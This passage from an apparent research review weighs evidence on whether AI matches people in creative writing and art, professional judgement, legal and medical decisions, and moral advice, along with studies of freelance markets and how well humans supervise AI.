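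The fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, but University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), an interview about the study, names Tony Tulathimutte as an author whose voice it could not match. The interview attributes this to the small number of Tulathimutte's books available for training and to prose that mixes transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone. The style of the prose is the more convincing explanation, because the amount of training text made almost no difference to the model's performance across the 30 authors.

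The experiment has two main limits as evidence about whether AI can replace writers. The human writers were imitating somebody else, which may not bring out their best work, and nobody had to sustain a plot or a character beyond 450 words. However, the experiment may understate what AI can do now, because the models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones.

Other blind comparisons mostly find a small advantage for AI or no clear difference. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. According to the forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the newspaper gave Claude Opus 4.5 famous excerpts and asked it to write its own versions, so the model started with strong ideas from human writers. Readers split evenly between the original passage from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood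 Meridian* and the AI's version.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human judges found AI and human stories largely indistinguishable across 11 dimensions of creativity. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured AI.

People are also poor at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* describes a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which participants identified AI poems correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Read infers that participants could detect some difference between the AI and human poems but misjudged which were which.

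### Variation and originality

AI generates ideas quickly and scores well on average in tests of originality, but the most creative people have scored higher. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a rope or a pencil. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, partly because many people gave dull ones, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots'.

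Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*. They compared models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning from one another as possible. Some models outscored the average person, but the more creative half of the participants scored higher, on average, than every model.

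Neither result is good evidence that highly creative people are safe from AI. Both studies used models that are now years out of date, and listing uses for a rope tests only a small part of the skill needed to invent a story or a logo. The results do suggest that outperforming the average person is a low bar for professional creative work, since clients don't hire the average person.

Another problem is that people's work can become more alike when they take ideas from the same source. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more like one another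 than the stories people wrote alone. Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI, even though it narrowed the range of stories available to readers.

Stories that AI writes by itself repeat themselves too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) measures how often models reuse the same character names and tests ways to reduce the repetition. A model's defaults may cause much of this sameness, since Chakrabarty and colleagues pushed GPT-4o towards the styles of 30 authors by changing its training. However, they did not measure whether the resulting passages were more varied as a group.

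### Selection

Language models are unreliable judges of creative work, which limits how far they can choose between their own drafts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, models judging stories strongly preferred the AI-written ones, although people saw little difference. On some dimensions the AI judge gave every AI story the same score, even though different models had written them, so those scores could not identify the best story. Epoch AI noticed the same bias towards AI work when it tested models on its own staff's tasks.

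Choosing well requires people to keep working after the first good result, and AI may weaken their motivation to do so. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (2025), Chen, Gong and colleagues ran an experiment with professional illustrators. AI helped them reach a decent picture quickly, but each further hour of work then improved it less than it would have without AI. A significant number of the illustrators accepted a lower final quality to save time. This was reasonable for each illustrator, but it means that having a professional make the final decisions does not guarantee professional quality.

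Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their expertise. Their judgements had been fairly consistent with one another, so the interviews do not show that their taste was poor. But if experts often prefer AI drafts, keeping experts to choose between drafts does not protect the people who write them.

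### Setting the brief

In all of these comparisons of finished texts, a person had decided what the work should be about. For Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the authors, describe their styles and pick sample passages, and the brief specified each excerpt's content in detail. For the newspaper's quiz, Claude rewrote a famous passage. The results therefore don't show whether AI can decide which story is worth telling.

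AI did write the briefs used for training in the experiment, but describing a finished scene is much easier than deciding that a book needs one. The researchers cut each author's books into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained the model to reproduce each excerpt from its description.

Audiences could also take over setting the brief from professionals, even if AI never learns to do it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that more than a third of the chatbot conversations in its sample involved generating fiction, including original stories, role play, fan fiction and erotica. These users decide what they want to read and have a model write it. Novelists can therefore lose readers to AI even if it never becomes able to come up with ideas for novels, though nobody knows how many of these users would otherwise have bought a book.

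### Freelance and stock-image markets

Demand for freelance writing and illustration fell soon after the tools arrived, but estimates of the size of the fall vary widely. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace for short projects, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers in affected occupations with those in less affected ones:

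effect = change for affected freelancers − change for less affected freelancers

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a slowdown on the platform. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, freelancers doing design, image and art work got 2.1 per cent fewer jobs and also earned 5.2 per cent less.

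Hui and colleagues found no sign that better freelancers were less affected by the fall, with quality measured by past earnings, client feedback, hourly rate and the skill level of earlier jobs. Some of the evidence suggested that top freelancers lost more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI replaced only mediocre creative work.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compared job posts for work that is easy to automate with posts for work that needs manual skills. Posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT's release, and posts for image work fell by 17 per cent after the release of image generators. According to the journal version, the 21 per cent fall came within eight months and left more freelancers competing for each remaining job. Writing posts fell most, by about 30 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces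 demand for some freelance jobs*.

The two studies' estimates differ by a factor of about ten, probably in part because they measure different things. Hui and colleagues measured jobs and earnings per freelancer, among people whose profiles were still active in April 2023. This excludes freelancers who had already given up, which may make the loss look smaller. Demirci and colleagues measured demand, and some of the missing job posts might never have led to a hire. Both estimates describe 2022 and 2023, so they cannot show the effect of current models.

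Illustrators who don't get paid per job have also cut back. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied established artists on Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga art, focusing on the majority who had not adopted AI as their main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators uploaded significantly fewer posts, and those who drew subjects that AI users favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. Comic artists cut back less, because a comic needs characters and a style that stay the same from one picture to the next, which image generators do poorly. This advantage may not last if the generators improve.

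Stock images offer the clearest view of a whole market, because buyers could choose between labelled AI images and human ones at the same price. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a marketplace that began to accept AI images in December 2022 if artists labelled them. The marketplace still banned them in some categories for legal reasons related to brand names, and the study used these categories as its comparison group. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives the latest estimates.

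| Effect of allowing AI images | Whole market | Work made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 images the marketplace would have sold without AI, it sold about 182, of which about 110 (60 per cent) were made with AI and 72 without. Human artists' sales therefore fell by more than a quarter, but total sales grew, so AI did not only take buyers from them. The 2025 version of the study put the rise in total sales at 39 per cent, less than half the later figure of about 82 per cent, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

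Some human artists stayed in the market by making work unlike AI's. Goldberg found that AI images cluster around similar features, while artists working without AI moved into niches. But niches do not always protect artists, since Goldberg and Lam found that production in some small markets switched almost completely to AI. AI displaced human artists less in pictures of people, perhaps because the marketplace requires a signed release from the person shown, which is harder to get for a generated face.

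Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, finds little evidence in several US datasets that generative AI has broadly reduced artists' earnings. This is compatible with the fall in freelancers' earnings that Hui and colleagues found. The average freelancer in their data earned only about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2 per cent fall came to roughly $10 a month, too little to show up in national figures.

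Surveys in Japan suggest that generative AI has reduced the income of a minority of creative workers. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22 per cent of about 300 visual creators surveyed in spring 2026 said it had reduced their income in the past year, mostly because companies ordered less work. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that the figure was about 12 per cent in an earlier survey by the Freelance League of Japan, and that 2.7 per cent had lost more than half their income. Creators in that survey described clients who wanted lower fees and shorter deadlines, often with AI tools. These are the respondents' own explanations, and some may blame AI for losses that had other causes.

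### Authorship

Whether people will pay more for work that a person made depends on what they are buying. The stock-image marketplace labelled its AI pictures and buyers chose them anyway, so a journalist who needs a photograph of a petrol pump apparently cares little about who made it. Readers of literary fiction may care more. Publishers certainly respond to suspected use of AI. *AI Fiction in the Wild* gives the example of the horror novel *Shy Girl*, which its publisher cancelled for that reason. Some people object to AI writing on moral grounds and would still object however much the text improved.

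The blind tests can't show whether readers would still prefer AI writing if they knew its source. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that testing this would take a separate experiment. Some of the writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed had already come to value the process and intention behind writing more than the finished text. Readers can reward intention only if they can find out who wrote the book. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human work, reliable proof of its origin becomes economically important.

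A distinctive voice may protect well-known authors less than the courts have assumed. In a lawsuit by 13 authors against Meta, Judge Chhabria suggested that AI-generated books would do little harm to the sales of established writers with loyal readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since the fine-tuned models won at imitating such writers. American copyright law protects an author's words but not their style.

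Price could also outweigh a preference for human authors. At the rate the researchers paid their writers, a 100,000-word manuscript would cost $25,000. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating the same number of words cost a median of $81, though that excludes the work of shaping the raw text into a novel.

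## Where does the claim that judgement stays human come from, and has it been tested?

The claim comes mainly from an economic theory of decisions, the instructions for the 2023 exposure ratings, and an index of abilities that AI supposedly lacks. All three assumed that judgement belongs to people, and none tested an AI model. In later studies, GPT-4 outscored doctors at diagnosis, and AI models applied legal rules more consistently than judges, though the judges may have had good reasons to depart from the rules. People often supervise AI badly, accepting some of its mistakes and overruling some of its correct answers.

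### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, divide a decision into two parts. Prediction estimates how likely each possible situation is. Judgement works out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. The decision-maker then picks the action with the highest

expected value = sum over all situations of *p* × *u*

where *p* is the probability of a situation and *u* is the value of taking the action in that situation.

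Suppose a lender gains £1,000 when a borrower repays and loses £9,000 when a borrower defaults. For an applicant with an 88 per cent chance of repaying, approval is worth 0.88 × 1,000 − 0.12 × 9,000, or −£200. Refusal seems to cost nothing, so the lender refuses. But turning away a reliable borrower may do harm, since the borrower loses a home and the lender loses a customer. If the lender judges this as bad as losing £500, refusal is worth −0.88 × 500, or −£440, and approval becomes the better choice. The decision changes because the lender has judged the harm of refusal differently, while the prediction stays the same.

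Cheaper prediction can make that judgement more valuable or less. The table shows the lender's choice at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of repayment | Value of approving | Value of refusing, if a wrongful refusal costs nothing | Value of refusing, if it costs £500 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −£1,000 | £0 | −£400 | Refuse either way |
| 88% | −£200 | £0 | −£440 | Depends on the cost |
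| 99% | +£900 | £0 | −£495 | Approve either way |

Without any prediction, the lender knows only that 80 per cent of applicants repay. It refuses them all whether a wrongful refusal costs nothing or £500, so there is no point in choosing between the two figures. A rough prediction identifies applicants with an 88 per cent chance of repaying. The decision about them depends on the cost of a wrongful refusal, so judgement becomes valuable. A very accurate prediction would put almost every applicant's chance close to 99 per cent or 1 per cent, and the choice between nothing and £500 would again make no difference to those decisions. Agrawal and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank that knows whether a card payment is fraudulent also knows what to do. It needs to compare the harm of blocking a genuine payment with the harm of allowing a fraudulent one only when it is unsure.

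Human judgement can also lose its value when somebody writes it down. Once the lender has settled on £500, a programmer can put the figure into software that approves and refuses loans unaided. Agrawal and colleagues accept this, and describe automation as encoding judgement in a machine's behaviour. They speculate that machines will handle common situations, where people already know the best action, and very rare ones, where nobody can do better than a standard default. People would keep the situations in between, at least until somebody studied their choices and programmed those too. Complex work is therefore not necessarily safe from automation under this theory.

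The theory assumes that AI can't exercise judgement, so it is not evidence for that claim. Agrawal and colleagues write in a footnote that "we assume that only humans can do judgment". They thought this reasonable because, beyond simple experiments in closed settings, AI had no way to work out what people value. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, described earlier, is at least a partial way to do so. A language model asked whether to approve a loan will also weigh the consequences without being given a figure for them, though tests are needed to show whether it weighs them well.

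### The prescribing example in the 2023 ratings

Eloundou and colleagues also included an assumption about judgement in their instructions to raters. They labelled the earlier example of prescribing medication E2, which earns half credit in the main exposure score. Their reason was that the model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a person must use judgement and knowledge "to make the final decision".

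The explanation gives no reason why a person must decide. The model might prescribe badly, the law might require a doctor's signature, or patients might insist on one. A rater who followed the example would tend to give half credit to other tasks that end in an important decision, however good the model was at making it. So a reader who concludes from the scores that decisions are partly protected from AI is repeating something the raters were told at the start. The negative coefficient on critical thinking, which people often cite as evidence, comes from the same ratings.

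The raters were also in a poor position to recognise when a decision needed expertise. Eloundou and colleagues report that the raters came from a narrow range of occupations and might misjudge how reliable a model would be in unfamiliar work. Most of the time they did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. Evaluating a patient's condition or approving a budget could be done by a junior employee following a checklist or by a specialist with 20 years' experience.

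Eloundou and colleagues were more careful than many people who quote them. They wrote that the need for human oversight is hard to predict, especially on tasks where models equal or surpass people. They also acknowledged that the raters had trouble with such decisions, and recommended that people who do the jobs label the tasks in future.

### An index of human abilities

Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management built an index called EPOCH, which stands for empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. Judgement comes under "opinion", where Rigobon (2026), in *The EPOCH of AI*, also lists ethics, critical thinking and causal reasoning. They arrived at the scores as follows:

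1. They began with the statistical limits of AI. According to a press release from MIT Sloan (2025), these tools perform badly when data are scarce or biased, when they must extrapolate far from their training data, and when moral dilemmas arise.
2. They interviewed experts about how people cope with such problems, and sorted the abilities involved into the five groups.
3. They combined O*NET's nearly 19,000 tasks into 750 clusters of similar tasks, since each description is specific to one occupation.
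4. They scored the work for how far it relies on the five groups of abilities, for its risk of automation and for its potential for augmentation.
5. They compared the scores with changes in US employment between 2016 and 2024.

MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* reports that all five groups were associated with employment growth, with hope first and opinion second. Loaiza and Rigobon never gave an AI model a task that needs judgement to see how it did. Employment is a poor substitute for such a test because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so most of the growth came before employers could have replaced anyone with it. Loaiza and Rigobon describe their regressions as "non-causal" in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work* (2025).

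Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the index depends on a good comparison of what AI and people can do, which nobody has yet. The first step, for example, relies on the claim that AI cannot extrapolate beyond its training data. If that were true, its recent proofs of long-standing conjectures would be hard to explain.

*How humans and AI can complement each other in the workplace* (2025) quotes Loaiza and Rigobon's three-part case for judgement in particular: accountability for AI remains unresolved, people are better at handling open-ended systems, and agency and self-determination are "inherently human domains". A test of AI could refute only the claim about open-ended systems, because the other two don't concern how well AI performs. Accountability depends on whom the law and other people hold responsible, and the claim about agency is close to a definition.

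Others have nevertheless started to use the index as if it measured what AI can do. The medical education article *Beyond the Screen* describes the EPOCH score as a measure of how likely a job is to be automated, and cites it in an argument about how to train doctors.

### Judges and language models

Posner and Saran (2025) tested this claim directly in *Judge AI*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which combined a more or less sympathetic-seeming defendant with a lower court decision that either agreed with precedent or did not. This let the researchers measure the effect of each factor separately.

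Sympathy for the defendant affected the judges' decisions. GPT-4o's decisions, like those of students in the same experiment, depended on precedent and not on sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

GPT-4o did the job better than the professional judges if a judge's duty is to apply precedent, but worse if judges should also show mercy in hard cases. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, their decisions reflected different values for the outcomes, and there is no correct answer to check those values against. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the failure of those prompts is weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same instructions.

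In a second experiment, it was clearer which answer was better. When a case involves several jurisdictions, a court uses rules to decide whose law applies. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the AI models applied these rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

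Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges, partly because a model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its decision. But Posner also argues that judges' published opinions often conceal how they decided, so this objection applies to people too. Another reason is that courts belong to a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressures, which would be hard to reproduce artificially. In a case so close that it could go either way, Posner wants a person to decide "so we can argue about it". That is a preference about who should decide, so it doesn't depend on how good the models are.

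Judges have gained from AI while still making the decisions themselves. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. A district with the median level of such judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase equal to 6.3 per cent of the average.

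Appeals fell slightly, so the extra speed doesn't seem to have made decisions worse, though people may also choose not to appeal because of the expense. The judges mainly used JudgeGPT to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Training led them to use it more for tasks such as improving a text and less for open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers take longer to detect. The experiment therefore shows the value of AI as an assistant to judges, but it did not test AI deciding cases.

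### Diagnosis and forecasting

AI has beaten doctors in some tests of diagnosis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 per cent. In a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues, a system built from several AI models correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. That gap exaggerates AI's advantage over ordinary medical practice, because the physicians were generalists who were not allowed to search the internet or consult a colleague. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models can probably do better than it did in the 2024 trial.

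Diagnosis is mostly prediction in the economists' sense. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a scan showing a liver mass that has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Deciding whether a biopsy is worth its risks, given those probabilities and what the patient cares about, requires judgement. A high score for diagnosis is strong evidence that AI can supply the probabilities, but much weaker evidence that it can make the decision about the biopsy.

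Contests between AI and expert forecasters have the same limit. Researchers usually score a forecast by how far the stated probability was from what happened. On the Brier score, for example, a forecast of probability *p* scores

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. The formula contains no value for the outcome, so a win for either side would not show who knows better what to do about an election result or a recession. It would matter for "judgement" in the everyday sense, since people often mean by it a talent for guessing what will happen.

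### Business decisions

Running a business requires both prediction and judgement over a long period. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a deliberately simple business simulation from early 2025. Every model tested had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered, and running out of conversation memory did not explain the pattern. In another test, a simulated software company with 175 tasks, some of which required contacting simulated colleagues, the best agents completed about 30 per cent without help. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither test is much evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

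The better evidence on current models comes from the tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI described earlier, in which agents dropped reasonable ideas too early or settled for their first attempt. Knowing when to persist with an idea and when to give it up is judgement in the ordinary sense. These results are the best support for the claim that some judgement still resists AI, although they come from a few tasks at two groups of researchers. They don't fit the economists' version of the claim, because the agents had already been given their users' goals and still chose poor ways to reach them.

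### Can people keep judgement by supervising AI?

A common claim is that AI can make recommendations while people check them and have the final say. Margondai and colleagues point out that this mixes two things people call judgement: deciding what to aim for and telling whether a piece of work is good. Researchers can measure how well people check work, and people are often poor at it when the work comes from AI.

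The largest study is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Most of the experiments used simpler AI systems than today's language models, and their results varied widely, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

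Simple arithmetic shows why a supervisor who helps a weak system can harm a strong one. Let *a* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the supervisor wrongly changes. Then

accuracy with a supervisor = *a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose a human supervisor corrects 40 per cent of an AI's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its right answers. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, supervision raises accuracy to 78.5 per cent. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the same supervisor lowers accuracy to about 92 per cent. Supervision stops improving accuracy once the AI is right about 89 per cent of the time. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A supervisor who prevents one fatal overdose may be worth having even if they also make many needless corrections.

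Experiments have found that people sometimes rely too much on AI and sometimes too little. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that other radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions and so gained nothing from them on average. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less attentively and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

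Better procedures could help people supervise AI. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many the supervisor catches, which would at least show an employer whether its supervision works. Another method has two AI models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. In one experiment, where the models had information that the judge lacked, this raised the judge's accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent. The gains were smaller or absent in other settings. Without such measures, supervision can be a formality. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask.

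### Does the skill fade with disuse?

A supervisor's skill may also decline once AI does most of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in a 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Machines take over the routine parts of a job, and people lose the practice that prepared them for the hardest parts, which are left to them. In the example above, if the supervisor's rate of catching errors fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the AI accuracy at which supervision stops helping would fall from about 89 to 80 per cent.

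The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible adenomas. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI did not improve detection.

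Aviation gives clearer evidence about which skills are at risk. Casner and colleagues found in a 2014 study that airline pilots' manual flying skills were largely intact after years of automation. The thinking skills needed to supervise automation had declined more, including keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

Research on older tools suggests that the decline is not inevitable. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 studies, found that using calculators in school improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. Margondai and colleagues raise the possibility that generative AI differs because it can take over the reasoning that a calculator leaves to the pupil, but they regard this as a hypothesis with little support so far. In a 2025 survey of 319 office workers by Lee and colleagues, those who trusted the AI more reported thinking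 less critically about its output, but a survey cannot show whether their ability had changed.

These pilots and doctors all learned their skills before they had the automation, so their results can't show how well someone who learned the job with AI from the first day would supervise it. Many people now entering these professions will learn that way.

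## Can AI reason about ethical problems as well as people?

Readers who don't know the source rate AI's written moral advice about as highly as an expert's, and sometimes slightly higher. AI is less dependable at picking out what matters in a messy case, and some models reverse their verdicts when only the wording of the question changes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short written dilemmas. Researchers have barely tested AI on the ethical work people do in their jobs, such as helping a hospital and a family decide whether to continue a patient's treatment.

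### Blind comparisons of moral advice

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) gave GPT-4 the 20 dilemmas the column published between May and August 2023, after the model's training had ended, along with one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. In one dilemma, a man had hidden from his spouse a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 answered that by keeping the secret, he had denied his spouse, a doctor who worked long hours, an informed choice about how hard to work.

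Three groups judged the advice: 100 people recruited online, 90 MBA students and 18 experts (13 academics and five clergy). Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written any of the advice.

| Raters | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Choices won by GPT-4 |
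|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Ethics experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

Only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant. The tie among experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because only six experts gave scores and only 12 made choices.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, later repeated the choice between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's with more online participants. Participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the sources and 46.8 per cent when they named them. In four dilemmas, including one about moving beach gear left to reserve a spot, people who had read both answers favoured AI less often than people who had seen only the question. In these cases Appiah had told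 the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model, GPT-4o, on 50 dilemmas from the same column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 raters judged its advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and saw no significant difference in nuance. Meincke and colleagues also point out that some of these columns appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model may have been trained on some of Appiah's answers.

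Ordinary people set a lower standard than a professional ethicist. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong, from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers then paired the best student answer on each act with GPT-4's first answer. A representative sample of 299 US adults rated the answers, and the final analysis included 286 of them. They preferred GPT-4 on seven of ten measures, including fairness, trustworthiness and intelligence, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

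Hardly any of the ten acts poses a real dilemma, so this experiment mainly compared explanations of verdicts that most people share. Style may also have helped GPT-4. Once the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time, and most cited word choice and length as clues. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

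### How good the advice seems and how good it is

All these comparisons measure how good advice seems to a reader. In mathematics or programming, researchers can check an answer against a proof or a test, but there is no agreed answer to whether someone should tell a spouse about a trust fund. Researchers use readers' ratings instead, and these can be wrong in several ways.

The raters may know less than the adviser. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about long and earnestly. The expert panel partly addresses this objection, since its members took a median of over half an hour and still found the two sources equally useful. But the panel was small, and the researchers recruited it mainly through their own contacts.

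Fluent writing can also make weak advice persuasive. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser could convince people that its ethical advice was good. Terwiesch and Meincke suspect that training on people's ratings makes a chatbot's advice more agreeable and less controversial. If so, studies in which agreeable answers score higher would favour the models for a reason unrelated to ethics.

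Averaging readers' ratings can also favor cautious advice over bolder advice. Suppose every reader gives a cautious piece of advice 5 out of 7. Half of them give a bolder piece 7, because it changes how they see the problem, and the other half give it 2. The bolder advice averages 4.5 and ranks lower, although a person facing the dilemma might gain more from reading it and could easily ignore it.

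In a study of moral decisions, Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder found that models exaggerated a bias that people also have. The models also had a systematic bias on yes-or-no questions that did not appear in people's answers. A reader can't notice these biases from a single well-written reply. Maier told PsyPost that advice can look compelling without being sounder.

### Finding the relevant facts in a new case

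Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests of AI's moral reasoning present problems whose morally relevant features have already been picked out. The test cases leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", and end with an explicit choice. Letters to an advice column have the same flaw, because the writer has already noticed a problem and left out most of what doesn't matter. People who come across an injured stranger in the street have to notice for themselves that the injury matters and the day of the week does not.

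Kilov and colleagues therefore split moral reasoning into five steps, shown in the table below, and ran two experiments. In the first, six models and some lay people answered 12 cases from published research. In the second, the models, lay people and professional philosophers answered 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The researchers took the new cases from an unpublished collection of stories and had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language.

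Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers, one step at a time. The researchers turned these choices into a skill estimate for each source with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that source *i* beats source *j* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

where *b* is a source's estimated skill and lay people have a *b* of 0. A model with a *b* of 0.33 would beat the lay answer about 58 per cent of the time, and one with −0.35 about 41 per cent of the time. These were the best and worst results for spotting relevant facts, achieved by GPT-4o on the published cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new ones.

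| Step | Published cases: models that differed from lay people | New cases: models that differed from lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the morally relevant facts | 4 of 6 better | 3 of 6 worse |
| Weighing their importance | 3 of 6 better | 2 of 6 worse |
| Giving reasons why they matter | 1 of 6 better | None |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | 1 of 6 better | None |
| Spotting missing information | 4 of 6 better | 1 of 6 better |

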